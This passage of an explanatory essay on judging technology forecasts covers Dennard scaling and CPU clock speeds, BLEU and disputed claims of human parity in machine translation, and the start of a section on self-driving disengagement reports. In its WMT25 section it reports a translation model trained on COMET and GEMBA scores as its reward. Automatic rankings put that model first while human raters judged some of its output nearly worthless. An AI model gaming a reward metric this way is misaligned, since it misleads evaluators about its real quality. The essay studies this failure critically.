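where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to fill it at a given voltage), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Iwai (2009) sets out the ideal version for a shrink to 0.7 of the previous length and width. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7, and clock speed rises by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The power of one transistor becomes

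0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

of what it was. Its area also falls to 0.7² = 0.49. Half the power in half the area means that each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. This is Dennard scaling, and while it holds, each generation brings twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast, with no extra heat.

The rule depends on the voltage falling. If the voltage stays the same, so does the power per transistor, at 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Each generation still fits twice as many transistors into each square millimetre, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

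Chip makers had never followed the rule closely. Danowitz and colleagues found that manufacturers held the voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s because other components used it, and that it then fell only about as fast as the square root of transistor size. The roadmap gives a similar figure, with voltage multiplied by 0.85 each generation instead of the rule's 0.7. The last column below shows the effect on power, given that clock speed was doubling.

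| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage stops falling | What chip makers had been doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 0.85 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |

In theory, then, chips had been getting twice as hot with each generation for years. Danowitz and colleagues calculate that power per unit of area should have risen 200-fold between the Intel 80386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4. It rose only about 32-fold by 2005, because designers found savings such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip. Early processors used so little power that nobody had to worry about the increase. But by 2000 a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 used 55 watts, and the 2004 Pentium 4 in Semiconductor Engineering's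 comparison was rated at 115 watts. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Kahng's 2013 account of how the group had revised its figures, puts the most the market would accept at about 130 watts. Chips had been getting closer to that limit as clock speeds rose, which the clock speeds themselves didn't show.

Lowering the voltage faster would have reduced power, but leakage limited how far designers could go. A transistor switches on when its voltage passes a threshold. When designers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast, and a transistor with a low threshold lets current through even when it is off. In the device table in Kahng's 2002 slides, planners hoped to cut the supply voltage from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016 and the threshold from 0.19 volts to 0.003, while the leakage current would rise a thousandfold. The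 plan called for 0.9 volts by 2006, but one AMD processor in Naffziger's talk needed 1.4 volts at full speed. Because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, each switch took about 2.4 times the planned energy.

The planners warned in the same chapter of the roadmap that chips built in the existing way would exceed their power limits more than twentyfold by 2016. The published clock speeds therefore assumed a large saving in power that nobody yet knew how to make. A forecaster who read only the table of clock speeds would have missed this warning. This suggests that forecasters who check whether a driver can continue should also ask what else rises with it, and how much more of that people will tolerate.

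### The stop in 2004

Intel had planned to follow Prescott, its latest Pentium 4, with a faster chip called Tejas, but cancelled it in 2004. It also moved up the release of its first dual-core chips by 12 to 18 months. These chips have two processors on one piece of silicon. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* links the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips with Intel's newest manufacturing process. Intel also decided to stop marketing its processors by clock speed.

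Intel had planned to sell a 4 GHz Pentium 4 by the end of 2004. In August it postponed the release to early 2005, and in October, Silicon Semiconductor reported, it cancelled the chip.

The roadmap took much longer to adjust. Kahng's 2013 account gives the successive growth rates, and the last column below shows the total growth each would produce over fifteen years.

| Roadmap revision | Annual growth in clock speed | Growth over fifteen years |
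|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 17% | 10.5 times |
| 2007 | 8% | 3.2 times |
| 2013 onwards | 4% | 1.8 times |

To keep chips within 130 watts with speeds rising 8% a year, the model had to assume 5% less switching every year, a saving that Kahng calls "magic". The speeds of real products were already visibly flat, but Kahng acknowledges that the group decided against 0% because it feared a flat line would stall the research on transistors and circuits that other kinds of chip still needed.

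That admission matters to anyone who uses such documents as forecasts. The roadmap listed what suppliers would have to deliver and marked in red the requirements that nobody knew how to meet. Kahng's slides list "requirement" against "prediction" as one of its tensions. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000), an update to the roadmap, had deliberately adopted the "most aggressive" values for some of its main figures. Setting targets this way is sensible for coordinating an industry, but it biases the numbers upwards. The 28.8 GHz figure was partly a target, so it is unfair to judge it purely as a failed prediction, although Kurzweil and others used it as a prediction when they copied it into charts of the future.

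### More ticks, less work per tick

By 2004 clock speed had become a poor guide to how fast a computer ran. A program's speed depends on the number of clock cycles per second multiplied by the work done in each cycle, and designers could raise the clock speed by sacrificing some of the work done per cycle.

The Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, did that. It needed 20 stages to recover from a wrong guess about what a program would do next, while its predecessor, the Pentium III, needed 10. Processors make these guesses constantly, because programs often reach a fork where the right path depends on a result that hasn't been computed yet. The processor picks a path and carries on. If it picked the wrong one, it has to throw away the work and start again from the fork, which takes more ticks in a longer pipeline.

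In *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor* (2001), Hinton, Sager and colleagues at Intel acknowledged that a 50% increase in frequency "might buy only a 30% increase in net performance". They compared a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 with a 1 GHz Pentium III, and the last column below divides their results by 1.5 to get the work per clock tick.

| Test | Speed of the Pentium 4 (Pentium III = 1) | Work per tick (Pentium III = 1) |
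|---|---|---|
| Scientific calculation (SPEC floating point) | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Video encoding | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| 3D games | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Video editing | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| MP3 encoding | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| General programs (SPEC integer) | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Desktop content creation (Winstone) | 1.13 | 0.75 |

Official scores from SPEC, the body that runs the standard benchmarks, agree with Intel's figure for general programs. The Pentium 4 scored 536 (SPEC, 2000) and a 1 GHz Pentium III in SPEC's list scored 448, a ratio of 1.20. The scientific result is the exception because the Pentium 4 had other improvements, including much faster memory access.

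Independent tests were less favorable to the Pentium 4. Shimpi (2000), in *Intel Pentium 4 1.4GHz & 1.5GHz*, ran SYSmark 2000 on a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 and a 1 GHz Pentium III with the same memory configuration, and the Pentium 4 scored 3 points lower. IT World Canada's *Pentium 4 ships and is a disappointment at 1.5GHz* reported tests in which a computer with AMD's 1.2 GHz Athlon beat three 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 machines on nearly every benchmark and cost less than any of them.

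Buyers usually saw a chip's clock speed before they saw those comparisons. Intel previewed the Pentium 4 in August 2000 with a speed of at least 1.4 GHz but, as Glaskowsky (2000) noted in *Pentium 4 (Partially) Previewed*, said nothing about its performance relative to the Pentium III. Stokes (2001) wrote in *The Pentium 4 and the G4e* that the lesson of the preceding years was that "clock speed sells". Some government agencies specified clock speed alone when they bought computers, a practice the European Commission criticised in 2004. Goodhart's law would predict a chip like the Pentium 4 in such a market.

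However, marketing is probably only part of the explanation. The Pentium 4 was faster than the Pentium III in all of Intel's tests, and its long pipeline made sense if clock speeds were going to keep climbing, as many experts expected. *The Revolution Inside the Box*, a researcher's retrospective, recalls that in 2000 the way ahead seemed clear to many, with ever deeper pipelines and faster clocks. Intel lengthened the pipeline again for Prescott, to more than 30 stages, and *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (2004) gives higher frequency as the reason.

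Lengthening the pipeline brought smaller and smaller performance gains. In one of Hrishikesh and colleagues' simulations, cutting the useful work in each stage from 10 units to 6 raised the clock speed by 50% but performance by only about 9%. The longer pipeline also used more energy per instruction, which brought the processor closer to its power limit.

After 2004, designers returned to shorter pipelines that did more work per tick, and accepted a slower clock in exchange. Danowitz and colleagues found that gates kept getting faster, but for several years this only made up for the extra time each stage took. The flat line on the chart therefore partly reflects a retreat from overly long pipelines, and it overstates the slowdown in useful speed.

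### Many slower processors

Computers continued to improve by a different route. If a chip has a fixed power budget, two slow processors can do more than one fast one, because power depends on the square of the voltage and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. The 2001 roadmap works through an idealised case. Replace one processor, or core, with two that run at half the speed and half the voltage. Together they do the same amount of work, and their power is

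2 × C × (V/2)² × (f/2) = CV²f/4,

a quarter of the original. Real chips cannot halve their voltage, but smaller cuts are still worthwhile. Naffziger's example has two cores at 85% of the original voltage and clock speed. By his estimate they deliver about 1.7 times the performance for the same power (the formula alone gives about a fifth more power).

The 2001 roadmap had also predicted this. It projected several cores per chip from that year's generation onwards and said that marketing would have to shift from "frequency" to "throughput". Its projection was again too optimistic, at least for desktop computers. The number of cores was supposed to double with each generation, a 32-fold increase by the 22-nanometre generation, but Intel's 4 GHz chip of 2014, made with a 22-nanometre process, had four cores.

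Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, estimates that processor throughput grew by a factor of 1.4 a year for more than forty years, or about a millionfold in total. Clock speed contributed the most, rising from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of over 1,300. Multiple cores contributed a factor of up to 32, and executing several instructions at once contributed a factor of 10 to 20.

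Individual cores also improved, though much less than when performance was growing by 50% to 60% a year. Danowitz and colleagues found that each new design between 2005 and 2011 ran single-core tests faster, even after they allowed for clock speed and memory size. But they warn that software accounts for some of the gain. Scores on one SPEC test rose eighteenfold on unchanged hardware as compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, improved. Many of the "single-core" scores may also have benefited from other cores.

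How much a program gains from extra cores depends on how much of it can run in parallel. Suppose a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N cores. The program then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which is known as Amdahl's law. If s is 10%, which Naffziger calls typical, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast instead of 8, a loss of 41%. A thousand cores would not get it past 10.

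AI training suits parallel chips very well because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. Thousands of simple cores can therefore share the work, as they do in graphics processors and the specialised chips that AI developers now use. Such hardware also saves power. According to the roadmap in 2001, circuits built for one task could do up to 10,000 times as much per unit of energy as a general-purpose processor. A forecast of the computing power available for AI based on Kurzweil's chart would have been badly wrong about clock speed, yet developers still got a vast increase in computing power. The end of Dennard scaling limits parallel chips too. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) warned in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* that it might soon restrict the number of useful cores, just as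 it had restricted the speed of a single core.

The loss was real for programs in which each step needs the result of the one before. A simulation that follows a single planet around its orbit can't calculate Tuesday's position until it has Monday's, however many cores are idle. Many other programs also lost out because they could have run in parallel but had been written for one core. In 2006 that still described most applications, according to Naffziger, and rewriting them was difficult and expensive. Before 2004 their owners could speed them up just by buying a new computer. Both kinds of program lost less than the gap between 4 GHz and 28.8 GHz suggests, because main memory had improved much more slowly than processors, and a faster processor would have spent many of its extra cycles waiting for data.

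## Whether the metric still measures quality at the top: BLEU and machine translation

The third check on a trend forecast is to compare the metric with direct judgement of the goal, using the best systems of the day, and to repeat the comparison as developers keep optimising for the metric. A metric that keeps rising, unlike a stalled one such as clock speed, gives no warning that the forecast may be wrong. Machine translation is a well-documented example. Researchers have measured its progress since 2002 with a score called BLEU. In 2018, developers began to announce that they had reached human parity, meaning that raters do not score a machine's translations significantly below a human's.

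Judging translation quality directly means paying bilingual people to read translations, which is slow and expensive. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU as a substitute. A human translates the test text once, and a computer then counts how many word sequences each machine's translation shares with that reference.

### Scoring a sentence by hand

For each length n from one word to four, let pₙ be the fraction of the machine's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is

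BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for leaving things out. It equals 1 if the machine's translation is at least as long as the reference. If the translation is shorter, B is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the translation and r is the number in the reference. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the report was published." The table scores three possible machine translations.

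| Machine's translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister stepped down on Monday after the report came out | 7/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 1 | 40 |
| The minister resigned on Sunday after the report was published | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 66 |
| The minister resigned on Monday | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.37 | 37 |

The top translation is correct and scores 40. The one with the wrong day scores 66, and the one that drops half the sentence scores nearly as well as the correct one.

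Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole tests rather than single sentences. They pooled the counts across all the sentences so that chance differences in wording from the human translation would average out. This works if those differences affect all the systems being compared about equally. But a system that habitually writes "stepped down" where the human translator writes "resigned" will lose points throughout the test.

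BLEU can also misrank translations of a whole test set. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest between systems, and its 2019 German-to-English test had two separate human translations. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) used one as the reference and calculated BLEU for the other and for the machine translations. The best machine translation scored 35.9 and the second human translation scored 21.9. Yet two professional translators who compared these two texts and the reference preferred the second human translation to both of the others.

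### When BLEU agreed with people

BLEU scores often agreed with human judgments, particularly when researchers compared systems of the same type. Such systems tend to choose similar words, so any unfair penalty in the scoring applies to all of them.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU scores could fail to match human judgments when comparing different types of system. In a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped to edit that entry, so its wording differed from that of the automatic systems. BLEU also underrated Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, relative to systems that had learned from translated text. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system but not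 for comparing systems that worked very differently.

Agreement also depends on how far apart the systems are. Suppose, as in the simple model of Goodhart's law, that the metric equals quality plus an independent random error. If quality has a standard deviation of τ across the systems and the error has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between metric and quality is

τ / √(τ² + σ²).

With a wide field of good and bad systems, τ might be 10 and σ might be 3, which gives a correlation of 0.96. Among the few best systems, τ might be only 2 while σ is still 3, and the correlation falls to 0.55. A metric that is good at telling bad systems from good ones can therefore be poor at choosing between two good ones.

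Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in 2020 that one or two very weak systems in a comparison could produce a high correlation between a metric and human judgments, and that this had misled people who tested metrics. The correlation fell sharply when they left those systems out. They also warned that a correlation calculated from a handful of systems varies widely by chance, so a low correlation among the best systems does not prove that the metric has failed for them.

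In WMT's 2020 contest, BLEU failed to rank the human judges' favourite system first for two language pairs. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, report that BLEU put one Japanese-to-English system 1.1 points ahead of its nearest rival, a lead that most papers would treat as a real improvement, but the judges put the rival first. For Chinese to English, the judges' favourite was only fourth by BLEU. Another metric, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, ranked the judges' favourite first both times.

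Few researchers were checking. Marie and colleagues went through 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems:

- 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% relied on it alone, without another metric or any human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 the second figure was 82.1%.
- Other researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade. Apart from the papers that introduced them, 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences.
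- In 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% of papers compared their scores with scores copied from earlier work.

Copying BLEU scores from other papers is risky because the score depends on how researchers prepare the text. Marie and colleagues took the output of one system, which scored 25.5, and changed only how they split it into words and standardised its punctuation. The score rose to 27.8, a gain about twice as large as the 1.1-point lead in the 2020 contest.

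### A large improvement that BLEU understated

BLEU could also make progress look too small. In 2016 Google replaced its phrase-based translator, which combined stored fragments of earlier translations, with a neural network that worked on whole sentences. On a standard English-to-French test, the new system scored about 39 BLEU, against 37 for a strong phrase-based system. But when bilingual raters judged the translations, the new system closed roughly 60% of the gap between Google's old translator and human translations, averaged over several language pairs. Google described this as a 60% reduction in errors.

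The two comparisons used different texts and different phrase-based systems, so they do not show exactly how BLEU points correspond to errors. But someone who followed only BLEU would have seen a two-point gain when translation changed most, about as much as Marie and colleagues produced by splitting the words differently. Neural translations were more fluent than phrase-based ones and differed in word choice, the kind of difference Callison-Burch and colleagues had warned about ten years earlier.

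Google's raters saw single sentences without context and, as Google acknowledged, did not always fully understand them. This weakness became central to the argument over human parity.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. This claim was stronger than one based on a high BLEU score because it rested on human ratings. Microsoft's working definition of parity was no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the machine's translations and for human translations.

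The test consisted of 2,001 sentences from WMT's 2017 contest. Bilingual crowd workers gave scores out of 100 to translations of a sample of these sentences, rating one sentence at a time in random order. Microsoft published the ratings, and Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) later split them by the language of the original author in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*.

| Original language of the sentences | Human translation | Microsoft's best system |
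|---|---|---|
| Chinese (92 sentences) | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English, which a translator had put into Chinese (89 sentences) | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both together | 68.5 | 69.0 |

Half of the "Chinese" text in the test had been translated from English, because WMT saved money by using the same pairs of texts to test both directions. For that half, Microsoft's system was translating the text back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that the original Chinese had a vocabulary 13% more varied, relative to its length, than the translated Chinese. Microsoft's system led only on the translated half, but people who need a Chinese news story in English rarely start with one that was translated from English.

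BLEU could not have exposed this problem. Graham and colleagues examined sixteen language directions at WMT and found that raters, on average, scored machine translations higher when the source text was itself a translation. For English to German, raters' scores were 6.5 points higher for such text, while BLEU scores were 6.3 points lower.

Two groups retested Microsoft's system in 2018 on text originally written in Chinese. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience. The translators compared the machine and human translations, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of a whole article. Those judging accuracy saw the Chinese original, while those judging fluency saw only the English.

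| Judgement | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Professionals rating single sentences for accuracy gave the machine a lead that was not statistically significant, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they rated whole articles. One article described an app for getting a badly parked car moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names in six sentences, including one that replaced WeChat with Twitter. A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that the name keeps changing.

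Toral and colleagues also kept the sentences in order, and they compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers. Both groups ranked the human translation above the machine's, but the gap was almost three times as wide for the professionals, who were less forgiving of the machine's mistakes. The human translations had problems too. In the half of the test that had come from English, one read "Take a look of the astounding architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that inexperienced translators had written these, or that someone had lightly edited a machine's output. The machine therefore won on that half partly because the human translations were poor.

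Graham and colleagues then criticised all three studies. Microsoft had collected more than 1,600 ratings for each system, but the ratings covered only 181 different sentences. The retests had used few judges, who often disagreed with one another. None of the studies had calculated statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real difference.

Statistical power matters here because Microsoft's definition treats the absence of a significant difference as parity, so a test that is too small will find parity between almost any two translations. Suppose the human translation is slightly better, so that the machine gets the higher mark in only 47% of comparisons. Graham and colleagues calculated that a test on 55 articles, the number in Läubli's study, would detect this about 8% of the time, and a test on 1,500 sentences about 81% of the time. There is good reason to distrust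 any claim of parity from a test as small as Läubli's, but his study found a significant difference, so its size is a poor reason to dismiss the result.

Graham and colleagues reran the comparison using text originally written in Chinese, with the sentences in their original order and about 900 different sentences per system. The human translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. A third set of translations, made by people correcting the output of an online translator, scored 76.6. The claim of parity was wrong, though for this kind of text Microsoft's system had become about as good as people correcting machine translations.

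### The claims of 2019

By the official human ratings of WMT's 2019 contest, machines matched humans from German to English and from English to Russian, and beat them from English to German. The organisers had by then stopped testing on text that was already a translation and started showing raters the sentences in order, but most raters were still crowd workers and none were professional translators.

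Toral retested the best system in each direction on twenty articles. The results below are for professional translators.

| Direction | Claim in 2019 | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Better than human | 36.9% | 34.9% | Parity |
| English to Russian | Parity | 42.3% | 34.4% | Human better |
| German to English, second human translation | Parity | 46% and 57% | 34% and 35% | Human better |

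The last row gives the two translators separately. A third evaluator, who was not a translator, preferred the machine to the same human translation by 66% to 19%. For this direction, WMT's raters had scored every translation against a reference, and the machine's wording was much closer to the reference than the second human translation's. Toral concluded that this had probably biased the original result. When the translators compared the machine with the reference, they found no significant difference, so whether the machine reached parity in this direction depended on which human translation it was compared with.

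One claim of parity, for English to German news, survived a retest designed to break it, and it is the earliest of these claims to do so. The result rests on the judgments of only two professional translators, one of whom slightly preferred the human translation and the other the machine translation.

### Choosing the best of many by a proxy

Developers also use metrics to choose among candidates, which may be a hundred trained versions of a system or many translations of the same sentence. They keep the candidate with the highest score, so its quality depends on the metric as well as on the number of candidates.

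Measure both quality and score in standard deviations from the average candidate, and assume that both follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. A candidate that scores m then has an expected quality of ρ × m. If E is the expected score of the highest of N candidates, the expected quality of the winner is

ρ × E.

| Candidates | Expected highest score (E) | Winner's quality if ρ = 0.8 | Winner's quality if ρ = 0.5 |
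|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 1.93 |

A developer who picks from 100 candidates with the better metric gets a quality of about 2.0. One who picks from 10,000 with the worse metric gets about 1.9, and would need nearly 20,000 candidates to match the first. The highest score grows very slowly with the number of candidates, while the quality of the pick rises in direct proportion to the metric's correlation with quality, so spending on human ratings may achieve more than spending on a wider search.

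The second developer would also report a winning score of 3.85, against 2.51 for the first, so someone who compared only the published scores would choose the worse system.

This arithmetic assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as among ordinary ones. That is a reasonable approximation when developers choose from candidates made without the metric in mind, but much less so when they train a system on the metric, because training can produce translations that score well for reasons unrelated to quality.

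### Training on BLEU's successors

When they were introduced, several newer metrics agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. COMET metrics use a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation. GEMBA prompts a large language model for a rating. Both can recognise that "stepped down" and "resigned" mean the same thing.

Developers then began to optimise for automatic metrics. Before WMT's 2025 contest, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that write several translations and use a metric to choose among them.

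One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in that ranking in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it with a COMET metric and a version of GEMBA as the reward, and the organisers' ranking relied partly on metrics closely related to both. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that this overlap probably explains the human scores in the table, which are out of 100 and cover translations from English.

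| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best-rated machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.1 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.5 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.5 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 82.1 |

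The system was good in several languages and was the strongest overall among the small, openly available models, so training on the metrics had not ruined it. But the metrics had overstated its lead everywhere, and in Egyptian Arabic they gave first place to a system that people considered almost worthless. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian variety. Metrics that receive no label for the target language can easily miss this mistake.

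Bhojpuri was the exception because the organisers did not trust the newer metrics for that language and used a variant of chrF instead. The chrF variant ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT second from last among the 18 machine systems that people later judged, and the judges ranked it last. The variant was less reliable for Maasai, where it ranked the same system first and the judges ranked it fifth among the machine systems.

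The organisers also used automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge. With 36 teams and 24 other systems to evaluate, they selected about 18 systems per language pair. A system that translated well but scored badly could therefore have been excluded before anyone read its translations.

By 2026 the older metrics had overtaken some of their replacements. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces a table of WMT's 2026 results for automatic evaluators, in which higher numbers mean closer agreement with human judges and 1 is perfect agreement.

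| Evaluator | How it works | Agreement on ranking whole systems | Agreement on individual passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on fragments of words | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET XXL | Trained on human ratings | 0.822 | 0.540 |
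| COMETKiwi22 | Trained on human ratings, needs no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

A version of BLEU ranked systems more accurately than three metrics designed to improve on it. A plausible explanation is that developers had switched from optimising for BLEU to optimising for the COMET family, although the mix of languages and systems had also changed. If that explanation is right, the language models now at the top of the table could become less accurate too, because developers already use them as rewards.

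Cohere, a developer of translation models, gives a further reason in *North Small Translate* (2026). When systems make few errors, differences in their xCOMET scores mostly reflect the metric's bias toward certain words. Cohere found this a particular problem on WMT's 2024 test, which was nearly solved for widely used languages.

Human judgement gets harder at this level too. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and expert translators then revised and averaged the scores to set a standard. For pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators' original scores matched the standard on which was better only 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 59.9% for Tencent's own automatic judge. The automatic judge was also far more consistent from one run to the next, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because a metric that always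 prefers formal Arabic would be perfectly consistent.

### Has machine translation reached human parity?

Machines had reached parity with human translation in many language pairs by WMT's 2025 ratings. The contest included a human translation in 15 pairs, and Kocmi and colleagues found that it ranked in the top group in only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, matched or beat the human translation in ten. The 2025 test was also harder than the 2024 one. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100 on the 2024 test.

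The old objection about judges still has some merit. Professional translators judged four of the 15 pairs, and a mix of translators and linguists judged another two. The human translation finished in the top group in five of those six pairs. In the other nine, judged mostly by crowd workers, researchers and students, it did so only once. The two sets of pairs also involve different languages, so this comparison can't show that the judges caused the difference, but it is consistent with what Toral found in 2018 and 2020.

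A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rejudge part of the 2025 English-to-Japanese test with clearer guidelines, seeing one, two, three or four translations at a time. The human translation had beaten every machine in the official results, but two machines outscored it by 1.3 to 5 points in all four versions of the new test. Two judges scoring the same translation typically differed by 17 to 20 points. For English to Japanese, the gap between the best machines and a professional is now smaller than the effect of changing the test.

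Parity with these human translations is also a lower standard than it sounds. Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT's translators are professionals, but that their work may not get the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. Literary texts received the highest marks of any category, possibly because judges who mark errors give full marks to a translation that is correct but lifeless. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best machine translation scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation scored 9.6. Several systems wrote Swahili instead. Unusable machine output could therefore count as parity there by Microsoft's definition.

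Parity on a test is not enough for someone who wants to publish a translation without checking it. Tencent's team examined 5,000 samples from real use and found that 56% of their previous model's translations had at least one accuracy problem, while 21% omitted or added something. *Hy-MT3* reports that the new model cut the share of samples with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%. Despite this large improvement, many of the new model's translations would still need an editor.

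Evidence from the labour market doesn't settle the question either. Toral and colleagues predicted in 2018 that human translators would "continue to find gainful employment for many years to come". They have, but on worse terms. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income, though those most affected may have been the most likely to reply. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American regions by their use of Google Translate and estimated that machine translation had prevented about 28,000 translators' jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. Much of that period came before any claim of parity that survived a retest, and customers may accept a translation clearly worse than a professional's if it is free.

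Machine translation seems to have reached human parity later than Microsoft announced, and in some languages before others. It had probably done so for English to German news by 2019 and for many widely used language pairs by 2025, but it has not for languages such as Maasai or for work that nobody will check. BLEU scores were not useful for predicting when this would happen. A forecaster could not have named a score that meant parity, because a good human translation might score 22 on a test where a worse machine translation scored 36.

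## How much reliability the milestone needs: self-driving cars

The fourth check on a trend forecast is to set the value the milestone requires before looking at the curve. Translation forecasters couldn't do this because no BLEU score meant human parity. For self-driving cars, there was a human standard to use, since governments count how often human drivers crash and a driverless car should crash no more often than that. But the best-known public metric was the distance a test car covered before its human driver had to take over, and nobody had agreed how large that distance needed to be.

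### Promises for 2019, 2020 and 2021

Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service in 2021. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was due to open a large-scale robotaxi service by the end of 2019, according to *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, announced deals in 2018 for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans.

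None of this happened on time. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but it had only about 600 vehicles that year. The Ford-backed developer Argo shut down, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

The promises also described different milestones. Ford and Cruise promised taxi services, which could meet the milestone by operating in part of one city. Musk promised cars that could be sent out to earn money wherever their owners lived.

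### What California counted

Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails and the autonomous mode switches off, or when the test driver takes over for safety. Test miles divided by disengagements gives miles per disengagement.

The test driver decides when to take over from the car, and the company then decides which takeovers to report. A nervous driver who grabs the wheel whenever a cyclist wobbles will produce a worse figure than a relaxed driver in the same car. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* warned that companies had a lot of leeway in their reporting, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

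The figures below are Waymo's. The first two come from The Robot Report, the third from Automotive Fleet and the last from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 |
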